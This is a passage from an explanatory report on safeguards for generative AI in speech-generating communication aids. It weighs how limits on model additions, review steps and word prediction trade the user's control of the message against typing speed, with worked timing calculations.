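# Safeguards for generative AI in communication aids, and what they cost users in speed and control

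## Communication aids, the people who use them and where generative AI enters

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers any method or tool that supplements or replaces speech. It includes signing, gesture, picture boards, alphabet charts and speech-generating devices, which are devices or apps that say aloud what the user types or selects. British researchers and clinicians often call these devices voice output communication aids. Most AAC users combine several methods, often with some speech of their own.

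Makers of these devices have begun to add generative AI. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language, can turn a few letters or keywords into a whole sentence. This saves a lot of work for someone who types with their eyes. But the model can also produce a sentence the person did not mean, or would never have phrased that way, and the device then speaks it as theirs. Researchers, makers and AAC users have proposed safeguards, or guardrails, against this: limits on what the model may add, a check before the device speaks, privacy controls, content filters, ways to show whose words a message contains, and control over the settings. Each has a drawback, usually more time or effort for the user, or less choice.

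### Who uses a speech-generating device

*Ability-based Keyboards for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* estimates that 5 million Americans have speech impairments that require AAC. In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) describe users ranging from children with impairments present since birth to adults who lose their speech through stroke, motor neurone disease or cancer. Many people with cerebral palsy, a lifelong condition that affects movement, use AAC from childhood. So do many autistic people, and Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) note in *It's Complicated* that, for some of them, the need can rise when they become overstimulated and fall again afterwards.

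A user's motor ability determines their access method, the physical way they make selections. Someone with good hand control can type on a tablet, while someone without it may use eye gaze, where a camera tracks which key they are looking at, or a single switch beside the head. *Telling tales* (Waller, 2018) describes how switch scanning works. For each letter, the user waits as the device highlights one row of the screen after another, presses the switch to choose a row, then waits again as the device steps through the items in that row and presses a second time to choose one.

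Users differ just as much in literacy. An adult with motor neurone disease who has read and written all their life can spell any word they like. But Waller, a rehabilitation engineer who has cerebral palsy, reports that up to 90% of people with complex communication needs from birth struggle to acquire functional literacy. Aphasia, a loss of language that can follow a stroke, often affects reading and writing as well as speech. People who cannot spell choose from symbols and stored phrases, and other people, usually adults around them, decide which words to store.

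The worry that communication aids give users other people's words is older than generative AI. Waller recalls that in the 1990s therapists and teachers questioned the ethics of simple word prediction, saying her colleagues in Dundee were "putting words into the mouths of children".

Some users are also still learning language. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a young child may not have a finished thought to express. Such a child needs time to work out an opinion as well as to express it.

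### How slow is slow

*Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, Koester and Arthanat's systematic review, provides the best pooled figures for typing, combining 39 studies. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eye-gaze typing usually reaches at most 10 words per minute. The right-hand column below shows how long a ten-word sentence would take at each rate.

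| Method | Words per minute | Source | Time for ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 125–185 | Waller | 3–5 seconds |
| AAC with word prediction or abbreviations | up to 12–18 | Waller | 33–50 seconds |
| Physical keyboard, typists with physical impairments | 12.5 on average | Koester and Arthanat | 48 seconds |
| Eye gaze | usually below 10 | Cai and colleagues | over a minute |
| On-screen keyboard with a cursor | 4.2 on average | Koester and Arthanat | about 2 minutes 20 seconds |
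| One-switch scanning with word prediction | 2.5 on average | Koester and Arthanat | 4 minutes |
| One-switch scanning, letter by letter | 1.3 on average | Koester and Arthanat | about 8 minutes |

The averages hide enormous variation. Among people typing on a physical keyboard the slowest managed 1.2 words per minute and the fastest 48.

The two scanning rows are also hard to compare, because the 22 people in the letters-only group and the 11 in the group with prediction are mostly different people. Nine of those 11 came from a single study. Word prediction made no difference there under the participants' original device settings, and helped (2.72 words per minute against 1.51) only after the researchers revised the configuration.

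Predictions take time to use. *Bridging the Communication Rate Gap* (Yusufali, Goetze and Moore), whose lead author is a long-standing AAC user, divides predictive typing into five intervals: typing, waiting for the prediction, reading the options, deciding whether any is suitable, and selecting one. A system can reduce typing time but lose that time again in the other four intervals. Yang and Kristensson (2023), in *Designing, Developing, and Evaluating AI-driven Text Entry Systems*, also concluded from simulations that fewer keystrokes do not necessarily mean faster entry.

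### What a slow turn does to a conversation

People take turns very quickly in conversation. Waller cites research in which a pause of around half a second disrupts conversation and one of more than three seconds becomes an awkward silence. A person typing at 8 words per minute produces less than half a word in three seconds.

This matters less in scripted exchanges such as ordering coffee, where the user can store the sentence beforehand and play it at the counter. In unscripted conversation among friends, the subject may have changed by the time the user has an answer ready. Griffiths and colleagues report that AAC users usually compensate by using fewer words. Most of their turns shrink to one or two words, and they mainly respond to what others say. Partners then see them as contributing less. Preparing longer remarks in advance reduces the effort, but Cai and colleagues observe that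 it makes conversation less spontaneous.

Jeff Higginbotham argues in the keynote abstract that opens Communication Matters' *CM2026 International AAC Conference Book of Abstracts* (2026) that timing mismatches between speakers and AAC users create misunderstandings, reduce participation and shift control of the interaction. Gavin Clifton, a Welsh writer with cerebral palsy who uses AAC, writes in the same booklet that people assume he thinks slowly because his words come slowly, and that they talk to whoever is next to him.

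### The path of one message

SpeakFaster, a research system that Cai and colleagues built at Google with outside partners, shows where an LLM fits between what a user intends to say and what the device speaks aloud. It is for literate people who type with their eyes. Commercial products differ in detail, but most text-based designs share its stages. The last column shows where a designer could place a safeguard.

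| Stage | What happens in SpeakFaster | What a safeguard can govern |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb" | How much of the message must come from the user |
| Context | The software attaches the earlier turns of the conversation, from both sides | What the device collects, keeps and sends elsewhere |
| Model | An LLM on a remote server predicts sentences that fit the letters and the context | What the model may add, and which content a filter blocks |
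| Candidates | Up to five full sentences appear on the screen | How many options appear, and how clearly they show added words |
| Selection | The user picks "I saw him play in the bedroom", or repairs a near miss | Whether and how the user checks the message |
| Voice | A synthetic voice speaks the sentence, which joins the context for the next turn | What the partner learns about the AI's part, and what record remains |

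Control of the settings cuts across every row, since somebody has to decide which of these safeguards are on.

In SpeakFaster the click that selects a sentence also speaks it, so the user has no later chance to stop it. If none of the candidates is right, the user can open one of the initials and spell all or part of that word ("bedr" is enough for "bedroom"). If a candidate is wrong by a single word, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can instead click that word to see alternatives with the same first letter. In the worst case the user types everything out. This fallback matters for control as much as for convenience, because it lets the user say something the model failed to predict.

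A safeguard at the context stage can directly affect speed. In simulations on a collection of written dialogues, the model found the exact sentence from the initials alone in about two-thirds of turns when it had the preceding conversation, and in roughly half as many without it. SpeakFaster's tests supplied most of the partner's side as text. A device for everyday use would probably need a microphone to capture what the partner says, and Frisch and colleagues mention cameras and identifying partners as other possible sources of context. They add that nobody yet knows whether AAC users, or the people around them, would want such monitoring.

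Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, tried the system, typing with their eyes. Both already used ordinary word prediction. One went from 4.05 to 6.54 words per minute in scripted dialogues after about four hours of practice. In unscripted dialogues he went from 4.37 to 6.38, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other man averaged 10.4 words per minute, against a baseline of 8.1. His two figures are not strictly comparable, because the baseline came from six months of daily conversation with relatives and carers, and the higher figure came from 27 phrases in test dialogues with an experimenter. The gains are worthwhile for both men, but they still communicate at less than a tenth of the speed of a fast talker.

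Much larger gains are possible if the user does less. Griffiths and colleagues consider a device that recognises the partner's speech and generates a reply with no input from the user. They used ChatGPT to simulate one in a chat about rain and a pub crawl. The replies were fluent and friendly but reflected nothing about the person who was supposed to be talking.

### What is on sale in 2026

Most commercial features are more modest. They fall roughly into four kinds: correcting or rewriting a message, expanding a short input into a longer one, suggesting replies, and translating text or generating pictures.

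In *Introducing AI Features For IOS Apps* (2026), the American maker PRC-Saltillo announced three AI features for its iPhone and iPad apps, including TouchChat and LAMP Words for Life. According to AbleNet's *AI Features in LAMP, TouchChat, and Unity Speech Apps*, one corrects grammar and spelling, another translates the message, and the third makes images for buttons. The features run on Apple's AI system, and the user must consent twice, first in the device's settings and then in the app.

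The typing app Predictable shows how quickly the market is changing. *Catching up with news about AI in AAC Apps* (Draffan, 2025) described the app, which PRC-Saltillo has since acquired, as learning from the user's own writing and not as generative AI. A year later, the Communication Matters booklet listed Predictable 8 with a Rewrite tool and a Phrase Builder that composes messages for a given context.

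Grid, from the British company Smartbox, has a Smart Prompt feature that lets users, clinicians and families write their own instructions to a model. Smartbox's *Text Talker AI beta* includes ready-made examples such as Expand, Adjust and Similar Words. Lingraphica, which makes products for people with aphasia and others, offers an app called Conversations that suggests replies.

Nearly all public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. PRC-Saltillo promises AI that preserves "authenticity, privacy, and user control". Zyteq, an Australian distributor of Grid, assures customers that AI "never acts on its own or speaks for you". Such marketing is evidence of what a maker intends, but very little evidence of what happens in use. The conference entries for Smart Prompt and Predictable 8 are exhibitors' sessions and deserve the same caution. Research and sales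 also sometimes overlap. Will Wade, who presented Smart Prompt for Smartbox, is the second author of *It's Complicated*.

In Lingraphica's own test with 13 people, all of them completed a conversation with the new app, compared with 56% with the older layout. No whole number out of 13 gives 56%, so the basis of the comparison is unclear. The company had picked people with strong comprehension, cognition and reading, and it concedes that the group was not representative. The completion rate also doesn't measure whether the replies were ones the person would have chosen to make.

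### Agency and authenticity

In a plenary abstract (conference booklet, p. 48), Clifton distinguishes authenticity from agency, two ideas that product pages tend to conflate. Authenticity is whether a message can "genuinely reflect who I am", in voice, vocabulary and identity. Agency is whether the user controls what they say, when they say it and how.

Agency and authenticity do not always go together. A user who deliberately picks a bland, over-polite candidate because it is quick has exercised agency, even though the sentence does not sound like them. A model trained on years of a person's messages might imitate their style perfectly but produce a message before they had decided to say anything, which would be authentic in style but involve no agency. Clifton holds that nobody can fully have one without the other, and that many AAC users seldom fully achieve either. His own experience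 suggests that AI can also support authenticity. After years with a robotic voice that did not feel like his, he now uses an AI voice that he chose and that comes close to feeling like his own.

*I, Robot? (2025)* warns that AI suggestions can weaken a user's sense of agency, and that a model that amplifies some parts of a person's identity can misrepresent them. Its lead author uses AAC full time and spent three months with a model trained on his own speech.

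Agency also includes timing, since "when" is part of Clifton's definition. *Me, Myself, and My Voice (2026)* cites research in which AAC users accepted less control over their words in order to deliver a joke before the moment passed. Giving up some of the "what" to keep the "when" seems a reasonable use of control, but it becomes a problem when the device makes that choice for the user. Measurements of speed will not show who made the choice, and Frisch and colleagues warn that a high rate of text entry can mask a loss of autonomy.

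Safeguards can also make communication aids slower. If a device requires one extra selection to confirm a sentence before speaking it, the delay depends on how quickly the user can make that selection. A keystroke took about half a second for the people who tried SpeakFaster on a touchscreen, but between 3.5 and 5 seconds for the first of the two men with ALS. At the average rate for letter-by-letter scanning with one switch, counting five characters to a word, a selection takes over 9 seconds, three times the silence that Waller describes as awkward. Reading the sentence before confirming it adds more time. Slowness already restricts what these users can say and when. A safeguard may keep an AI from speaking too freely and taking away some of their control over the words, but the delay can make them miss their turn in the conversation.

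## Limiting how much the model adds to a message

A designer can keep an AI from saying things the user didn't mean by having the user supply more of the message. At one extreme, the user types every letter and the model only makes the letters easier to reach. At the other, the user types nothing and the model has to compose the whole message from what the partner has said. The University of Maryland's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* describes both extremes. Typing word by word gives the user full agency but is very slow, while a joke button is fast but will probably not tell the joke the user wants to tell.

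### Five designs, from single letters to whole replies

| Design | What the user supplies | What the software does | What the user gets | Typical failure | Selections for "I want to go home" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character prediction | Every letter | Estimates which letter comes next | Likely letters that are larger or quicker to reach | Unusual words take longer | 18 |
| Word prediction | The first letters of a word, or none | Ranks words that fit the letters and the sentence so far | A short list of words | The list lacks the word, so the user has read it for nothing | about 7 |
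| Abbreviation expansion | The first letter of every word | Finds sentences that fit the letters and the conversation | A few whole sentences | Right letters, wrong meaning | 6 |
| Keyword expansion | One or more content words | Writes sentences around those words | A few whole sentences | Invented details, or a keyword that disappears | 5, for "home" |
| Reply generation | Nothing | Writes answers to what the partner said | A few whole replies | A fluent reply that the user never had in mind | 1 |

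The last column includes the press that speaks the message and assumes the right option appears the first time. The figure for word prediction uses an average saving of about 65%, from simulations in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025). For a sentence this short, using a keyword instead of initials saves only one selection.

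Character prediction suits interfaces where selecting each letter takes a lot of effort. In Dasher, the user steers a pointer through nested boxes of letters, and likelier letters get larger boxes. Some brain-signal keyboards need several rounds to identify one letter, and a good prediction reduces that number. LLMs predict tokens rather than individual letters, and a token can be anything from one letter to a whole word. Gaines and Vertanen's method removes the unfinished word, has the model generate it again, and adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that share the same next letter. After "yeste", a naive reading of the model's predictions gives "r" a probability of 0.0047 as the next letter, while their method gives it 0.9999.

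Even in a letter-by-letter system, a model can change the text afterwards. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a keyboard for people with total paralysis, who choose letters by blinking. An LLM then speeds up the typing and corrects spelling, spacing and capitals. Ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast with it as with three other methods. But the accuracy test covered only four patient requests, including "hot" and "change body position", too few to show how often the LLM would change an unusual word.

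With word prediction, the user still approves every word, so the model can add little that the user did not intend. However, in *The Impact of Number of Predictions on User Performance*, Adhikary, Isom and Vertanen (2022) found that offering more predictions did not make people faster on a keyboard where they select a key by resting on it.

### What five letters can settle

Suppose someone in hospital types "iwtgh", meaning "I want to go home". The letters also fit "I want to get help" and "I went to get him". Software can check that every candidate has five words beginning with i, w, t, g and h, in that order. This excludes most inventions, such as an added "please" or "because the food is awful". But the check can't distinguish going home from getting help, and a nurse would respond very differently to the two.

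The model can also add a negative the user didn't intend. "I can do that" and "I can't do that" both shorten to "icdt", and the same happens with "do" and "don't" or "is" and "isn't". The user has to spot a small difference on the screen that reverses the meaning.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much the user has specified. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Five letters carry at most about 23.5 bits, enough to distinguish about 11.9 million combinations. Real initials carry less, because far more English words begin with "t" than with "x". The model supplies the rest of the message, using its knowledge of the language and the conversation so far.

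Gaines and Vertanen's results allow an estimate of how much information a model must add when a user types only the first letter of each word. Their best models needed about one bit per character to specify everyday spoken-style messages. These averaged 40 characters, so a typical message takes about 40 bits, and the initials of its roughly eight words supply at most 37. They also tested prepared talks by an AAC user with ALS, whose sentences averaged 94 characters and 18 words. Such a sentence takes about 110 bits, and its initials supply at most 85. The model must therefore add at least 3 bits to the everyday message and at least 25 to the sentence from a talk, and every missing bit doubles the number of possibilities. These averages ignore the preceding conversation, which can supply some of the missing information, but they explain why initials work much better for short, ordinary remarks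 than for long, original ones.

The keyword "home" has four letters, one fewer than the initials "iwtgh", but it constrains the sentence far less. It specifies one word and leaves open the sentence's length, its tense, who it is about and whether it is a question. "I want to go home", "Is Mum home?" and "Don't put me in a home" all contain it.

### Rules the model cannot break, and rules it can

Designers can enforce a limit more or less strictly, and Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) tried both approaches in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*. With OLMo 2, a model whose workings are open, they applied a pattern during generation to block any sentence with the wrong number of words or a word starting with the wrong letter. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, they described the required letters in the prompt and relied on the model to comply.

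Keyword systems usually have to rely on looser limits. *Controllable Response Generation for Assistive Use-cases* (2021) trained a model to favour the user's keywords or similar words, which makes a keyword likely to appear but does not guarantee it. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) includes a prompt that tells the model to write one sentence from the keywords and add no further details.

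An instruction like that is worth having, but software can't easily verify that the model has followed it. A few lines of code can check initials, whichever model wrote the sentence, but checking for "additional details" requires a judgement about meaning, because a keyword system has to add words to be useful. For example, turning "home" into "I want to go home" adds a person, a wish and a direction.

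### The systems of 2022 to 2024

In *KWickChat*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a keyword system on GPT-2, a small predecessor of today's LLMs. The model received the user's keywords, a few facts about the user and up to three earlier exchanges, and wrote several possible replies. The team trained it on about 11,000 dialogues in which crowd workers played invented characters.

The reported keystroke savings of about 71% come from a simulation. The researchers did not include AAC users, arguing that it would be wrong to burden them with an unproven prototype when they depend on their devices. A program extracted keywords from each target sentence, and the simulated user accepted any candidate with a word error rate of up to 0.65. That rate is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the candidate into the target, divided by the number of words in the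 target.

This threshold is very lenient. If the target is "I want to go home", then "I want to get help" passes easily, because two wrong words out of five give an error rate of 0.4. "I don't want to go home" has a rate of only 0.2. The 71% may therefore include an unknown number of messages that mean something quite different from what the user intended.

Shen and colleagues also asked two judges to rate 400 generated sentences, four for each of 100 exchanges, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best sentence for each exchange had a median rating of 4, but many of the others scored 1. In one published example, the character liked hunting and shooting with a bow, and the keywords were "remodel", "bow" and "hunting", yet the model generated a sentence denying that the character owned a bow. In another, the keywords "nice", "what" and "book" produced a remark about listening to rap music. The model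 had taken the music from the stored facts about the user and left out the book. Current models write much better sentences than GPT-2, which also makes their errors harder to notice.

A year later, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, tried live suggestions with 12 AAC users aged 25 to 74, whose access methods included eye gaze and switch scanning. The prototype could extend a short reply, answer a question using background information about the user, or turn a brief input into a request for help. When a partner asked how things were going and the user typed "OK", the four suggestions included "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". The second is noticeably more cheerful than what the user typed.

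The participants thought that such phrases could save time and reduce physical and mental effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities* (Borgula, 2023) reports that they found suggestions could be too formal and hide their personality. Valencia told Borgula that AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words". This is good evidence of what a varied group of users wanted after trying a prototype, but it does not show how often they would accept a bland sentence in a hurried conversation.

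SpeakFaster limited the model more tightly by requiring users to type the first letter of every word. In simulations on dialogue turns of up to ten words, Cai and colleagues found keystroke savings of 66%, against 48% for an ordinary phone keyboard's word predictions. Their test was much stricter than KWickChat's because they counted every extra press needed to repair a sentence and ended the simulation only on an exact match.

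Saving keystrokes did not reliably make people faster. Nineteen people who did not use AAC tried SpeakFaster on a phone. Compared with the phone keyboard, their keystroke savings rose by 56 percentage points in scripted dialogues and 45 in unscripted ones. On average, their speed increased by 13% with a script and fell by 10% without one, and Cai and colleagues found no significant overall difference. With this design, users must reduce every sentence to its initials, which takes effort. Participants had to do this while thinking of a reply, and in unscripted dialogues the time between their keystrokes grew by 87%. Some unscripted turns took more keystrokes than typing the sentence in full, probably because people made mistakes or changed their minds.

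For the man with ALS who took part in the laboratory study, a keystroke took several seconds, so saving one was worth much more. Initials alone were enough in 78% of his scripted trials and 67% of his unscripted ones. When a candidate was nearly right and he asked for a replacement word, the software offered the one he wanted 58% of the time in scripted trials but only 21% in unscripted ones. Cai and colleagues attribute this drop to differences between his vocabulary and the model's training dialogues. Reading also took time, and he needed about 13 to 21 seconds on average to choose a sentence, according to the earlier version of the study by Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users*.

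The unscripted laboratory tests were also easier than real life. Participants had to keep each turn under ten words and leave out personal information, which excluded many of the names, places and private jokes that a general model can't guess.

### What has followed since 2025

Newer models guess better, especially with more context. Lacosse and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on abbreviations in which the user types ten very common words in full and only the first letter of other words. "Not" is among the ten, which protects some negatives, but "can't" still has the same abbreviation as "can". One part of the test used 150 human conversations about photographs. For opening lines, the model's five candidates included the right meaning 73% of the time with context, about twice the rate without it. The rate reached 88% on scenes and sentences that other AI models had generated.

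A candidate counted as a match if a second language model rated it as having the same meaning, sentiment and intent as the original, even if the wording differed. No AAC users took part. The context also included details that would be hard for a real device to obtain, such as the speaker's emotion and purpose. Withholding emotion, purpose and how explicitly the speaker was talking lowered the match rate by 17 percentage points in the generated scenes. A working device would have to ask the user for this information, which takes more selections, or infer it, which means guessing how the user feels as well as which words they want. Lacosse and colleagues show how far apart two readings can be with "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", which could mean "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception".

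Initials are of little use to someone who cannot put a sentence together. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) describes a prototype for people with aphasia who can recall keywords but struggle with grammar. The user first presses a button to make a request, ask a question or state a fact. They then enter two to four keywords for who, what, when and where, and ChatGPT writes three simple sentences. The device can read these aloud before the user confirms one. The choice of button carries at most 1.6 bits of information, but it settles whether "home" belongs in "I am going home" or "Can I go home?", which the keyword alone leaves unclear. For these users, a button for the type of sentence is a more practical safeguard than a strict limit on added words, which would stop the model from supplying the grammar they need.

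Other recent designs draw on stored information about the user. *SocializeChat* (2025) suggests sentences based on personal memories. Sixteen older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments used it for about 15 minutes each, averaging 16 rounds of conversation. Most felt that the suggestions matched their thoughts and memories, and they customised suggestions only twice on average. The suggestions may have been right, or people may have accepted ones that were close enough. Models that learn from someone's past conversations also raise privacy questions.

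Some systems generate the keywords too. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* uses an LLM to propose keywords from the partner's question, and the LLM is prompted to include opposites, such as "no" alongside "yes". The user picks from a menu of these keywords, so without the opposites they might have no way to disagree. If the menu had eight options, the choice would carry at most 3 bits of information.

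Lingraphica sells an app, Conversations, that takes a similar approach. Users can provide keywords and choose an intent, such as agreeing or asking a question, but both steps are optional, and the software can suggest the keywords. Users can therefore decide at each turn how much to contribute. If a tired user skips both steps, the reply is based largely on what the partner said. Griffiths and colleagues compare fully automatic replies with facilitated communication, a discredited practice in which a helper guides a disabled person's hand across a keyboard.

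A single keyword can also give the model too little to work with. Zyteq, a distributor, published an anecdote on its blog about a user called Trinity Joy, who was upset about a possible operation because she hates intravenous drips. She entered "IV" and selected Expand, but nothing very meaningful appeared. The person with her had already guessed the problem by asking yes-or-no questions, and her mother had filled in the background. This is only one story, but sellers seldom publicize their products' failures. A larger model would write more fluently about drips, but it would still lack the information about the operation unless someone had supplied it.

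### A dial for the model's influence

A designer could let the user adjust the limit instead of fixing it in advance. Gaines and Vertanen ask anyone who builds on their models to let users control whether and how much the language model contributes to the text. They want people to be able to express exactly what they mean, even when the model assigns it a low probability.

They leave the mechanism to the designer. One standard approach is to combine the evidence from the user's selection with the model's prediction, and give the prediction an adjustable weight *w*:

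score of a letter = evidence from the user × (probability from the model)^*w*

At *w* = 0 the model has no effect, and at *w* = 1 it has its full effect. Suppose a person who types by eye gaze wants to write "Call Gwen". After "Call G" they look at the W key, which is next to E. The eye tracker is slightly inaccurate, so its evidence favours W by only 4 to 1. The model was trained on far more names like George and Gemma, so it rates E as 50 times more likely than W. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of *w*.

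| Weight *w* | Which letter wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, by 12.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | E, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.25 | W, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0 | W, by 4 to 1 |

Above a weight of about 0.35, the model's prediction overrides the user's choice of W in "Gwen". Lowering the weight fixes this but leaves more tracking errors uncorrected. If the user had wanted to call George and the tracker had slipped towards W, a high weight would have corrected the mistake, whereas with a low weight they would have to delete the wrong letter and try again.

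A high weight adds the most effort to unlikely messages, such as those with an unusual name, a dialect word or a surprising opinion. The model rates other letters as more likely at almost every step, and the extra effort adds up over the sentence, while common sentences become slightly easier to write with each letter. Dasher keeps unlikely letters on the screen as small targets, so the person can still write anything, only more slowly. A system that shows five complete sentences leaves out the intended message if it ranks sixth, and the user then has to spell it out after already spending time typing initials and reading candidates.

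Gaines and Vertanen's tests include a small example of this effect. Adapting a model to everyday conversation raised simulated keystroke savings on spoken-style messages from 65.1% to 67.2%, but it made the AAC user's talks slightly harder to predict, lowering savings from 63.1% to 62.7%. The drop is tiny and comes from one person's talks, so it can't establish a general rule.

A dial for whole sentences would need a different design. It could require the user to type more letters, reject candidates that add content words, or turn off sentence suggestions and leave word prediction on. The prototype that Valencia and colleagues tested had a slider that set how varied the candidates were. More variety gives the user a wider choice, but it doesn't keep any candidate closer to what the user typed.

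### Keeping the wording costs keystrokes

Tighter limits preserve more of the user's wording but usually save fewer keystrokes. How much time this adds depends on how long each selection takes. For "I want to go home", typing initials takes 12 fewer selections than spelling everything out. That saves 108 seconds with one-switch scanning at about 9 seconds per selection. Someone who types a key every half second saves 6 seconds, and reading the candidates could take up much of that. Typing the keyword "home" instead of initials saves one more selection, which is 9 seconds for the switch user and half a second for the fast typist. The tighter design, initials, is therefore only slightly slower for short messages. The difference grows with longer sentences, where two or three keywords might replace twelve initials.

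Good word prediction also weakens the case for giving the model more freedom. Gaines and Vertanen calculated that entering their average spoken-style sentence by eye gaze, at one second per selection, would take about 40 seconds without prediction, 16.0 with an older statistical model and 13.1 with their best LLM. Most of the saving was therefore available before LLMs, in a design where the user chooses every word. These times assume a user who makes no errors and spends no time reading the suggestions, so real savings would be smaller.

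Their average keystroke savings of 65% were close to the 66% that Cai and colleagues reported for abbreviation expansion, but the two simulations used different texts and counted different actions, so the similar figures don't mean the methods are equal. On SpeakFaster's own test text, abbreviation expansion saved many more keystrokes than word prediction. The word predictor in that comparison was a phone keyboard with an older kind of language model, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

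Another approach limits the source of the added words rather than their number. *'What I Think about When I Type about Talking'* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) describes GenieTalk, a prototype that combines ordinary word prediction with whole sentences the user has typed before. The user can take all of a sentence or only the beginning. If GenieTalk offers "I went home last night in a taxi", selecting "night" copies the first five words, and the user can type a new ending. The reused sentences also keep any unusual grammar, which another AAC user told Waller he would want to preserve as part of how he communicates.

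Waller has used GenieTalk on and off since 2019 and says it is the first time she has felt she was communicating "with my voice, not with someone else's text". She is also one of its designers, and the article is a reflective discussion with no measurements of speed. GenieTalk avoids much of the trade-off between speed and control when someone retells a story or repeats a request, because they can produce a long sentence entirely in their own words with very few selections. It has no sentence to offer when they want to say something for the first time, so they have to type it with word prediction.

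## Checking a message before it is spoken

Even a strict limit can let through "I want to get help" when the user means "I want to go home". Most designs therefore include a review step, in which the user reads, edits, accepts or rejects a candidate before the device speaks it. Reviewing gives the user final control over the message, but it can use up much of the time the AI saved.

### Forms of review

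| Form of review | What the user does | Reading | Attention | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates | Picks one of several sentences | Each candidate until one fits | Moves from the keyboard to the list and back | One selection |
| Silent preview | Reads the chosen sentence while the device stays quiet | The whole sentence again | Stays on the screen while the partner waits or talks | None, unless something is wrong |
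| Editing part of a sentence | Replaces, adds or deletes a word | The sentence, then any alternatives for the word | Finding the error while remembering the intended wording | Two or more selections |
| Separate "speak" action | Presses a key to play the text | None | Choosing the moment to speak | One selection |
| Repair after a wrong message | Tells the partner about the mistake and says something else | The new message | Composing while the partner reacts to the wrong message | A stored phrase or a new sentence |

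All of these assume that the user can read or recognise the candidates.

Designers combine these forms in different ways. SpeakFaster speaks a sentence as soon as the user selects it, whereas GenieTalk copies the chosen words into a bar at the top of the screen and waits for the user to press Speak. The extra press also lets the user prepare a remark and hold it until the partner pauses.

Where suggestions appear on the screen affects how tiring they are to check. Waller and colleagues describe a common layout in which word predictions sit between the keyboard and the message, and stored phrases are on a separate page. Someone who types slowly with one finger has to keep looking away from the keys, often to find nothing suitable. GenieTalk puts each prediction beside the letter the user is likely to type next, because AAC users tend to look where they are typing. Waller also found her own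 phrases quicker to check than unfamiliar text, since she only had to recognise them.

Some devices treat a stored sentence as one block. Waller and colleagues report that users often struggle to change a single word in it, so they either speak it as it stands or retype all of it. Correcting a mistake after the device has spoken can take even longer. According to Waller and colleagues, slow repairs discourage users from trying unfamiliar features. Some people prefer to communicate through a skilled human partner, and accept that the partner will occasionally misinterpret them.

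### How much time review takes

A simple model shows when an AI suggestion is worth checking:

time with AI = input + model delay + reading + selection + (*p* × time to type in full)

Here *p* is the chance that no candidate fits, in which case the user gives up and types the whole sentence. On average, the AI saves time when

*p* < 1 − (input + model delay + reading + selection) ÷ time to type in full

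Suppose the user wants to say a 60-character sentence and can get suitable candidates by typing 15 characters of keywords. The model takes 2 seconds to respond, and the user takes 3 seconds to read each of four candidates. The table applies these invented but plausible figures to three typing speeds, counting five characters to a word. It leaves out the press that speaks the message, which either method may need.

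| | One-switch scanning, 1.3 words per minute | 10 words per minute | 40 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the full sentence | 553.8 s | 72 s | 18 s |
| Typing the keywords | 138.5 s | 18 s | 4.5 s |
| Waiting for the model | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Reading four candidates | 12 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Selecting one | 9.2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| AI route if a candidate fits | 161.7 s | 34 s | 20.5 s |
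| AI saves time if it fails less than | 71% of the time | 53% of the time | Never saves time |

The person who types 10 words per minute can therefore save time with a model that fails almost half the time, while the person who types 40 loses time even if the model never fails. Under these assumptions, a model that never fails helps only people who type more slowly than about 34 words per minute. That threshold falls to about 25 if the model fails one time in five, and to about 11 if it fails half the time.

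The model's estimate of 14 seconds to read and select a sentence may be too optimistic. The man with ALS who tested SpeakFaster in the laboratory took about 13 to 21 seconds to choose one. If the person in the middle column took 21 seconds, the AI would save time only if it failed less than 43% of the time.

The average also combines two very different times. At 10 words per minute, the user finishes in 34 seconds when a candidate fits and in 106 seconds when none does. A person may reasonably prefer a predictable 72 seconds, particularly if the partner tends to walk away or change the subject.

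The model can also help decide how many candidates to show. Reading one instead of four saves 9 seconds. For someone who types 10 words per minute, this is worthwhile if it raises the failure rate by less than 12.5 percentage points. For the switch user, who needs over nine minutes to type the full sentence, the limit is 1.6 points. With a single candidate, the fast typist's AI route takes 11.5 seconds, which is faster than typing if the AI fails less than 36% of the time. Slow typists therefore benefit from a longer list and fast typists from a very short one, although each extra candidate may also add a scanning step for a switch user.

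Partial editing can save a lot of time when the candidates are nearly right. Suppose the person who types 10 words per minute finds no exact match among the candidates 40% of the time. If they type the full sentence after every miss, using the AI takes 62.8 seconds on average, only 9 seconds less than ordinary typing. If half of those misses need just one new six-letter word, which takes about 9 seconds to select and retype, the average falls to about 50 seconds.

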